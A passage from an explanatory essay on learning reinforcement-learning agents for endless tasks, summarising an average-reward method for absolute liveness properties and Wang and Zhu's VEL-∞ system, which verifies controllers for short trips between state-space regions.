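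*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) removes the need to reset the environment or build a model of it, but for a smaller class of problems. It covers *absolute liveness* properties. If a behaviour satisfies such a property, it still does after we add any finite sequence of rounds to the start. "Delete at some time" is an absolute liveness property, but the deletion rule isn't, because the added rounds could contain an unlawful deletion. The method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where, for example, it can permanently lose access.

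### Splitting the task into short pieces

Since properties with deadlines are learnable, one might divide an endless task into short ones. Yuning Wang and He Zhu do this in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, for tasks such as driving a car back and forth between two positions forever or touring a set of rooms without hitting a wall.

Wang and Zhu's system, VEL-∞, turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are short trips between them. It learns a separate controller for each trip, then verifies that the controller gets from anywhere in the first region to somewhere in the second within a fixed number of steps, without breaking the safety rule on the way. If the last trip in a cycle always ends inside the region where the first one starts, the agent can repeat the cycle forever. They report that their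 agents outperform standard reinforcement learning methods, both at the tasks and at obeying the safety rules.

The resulting guarantee covers every possible run, so it is stronger than the one PAC learning offers. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Wang and Zhu assume that the equations of motion and a limit on the random disturbances are known. They use learning to find the controllers and the equations to prove that the controllers work. In the two-world example, the corresponding knowledge would include which channel leads to approval, which would leave the agent nothing to learn.
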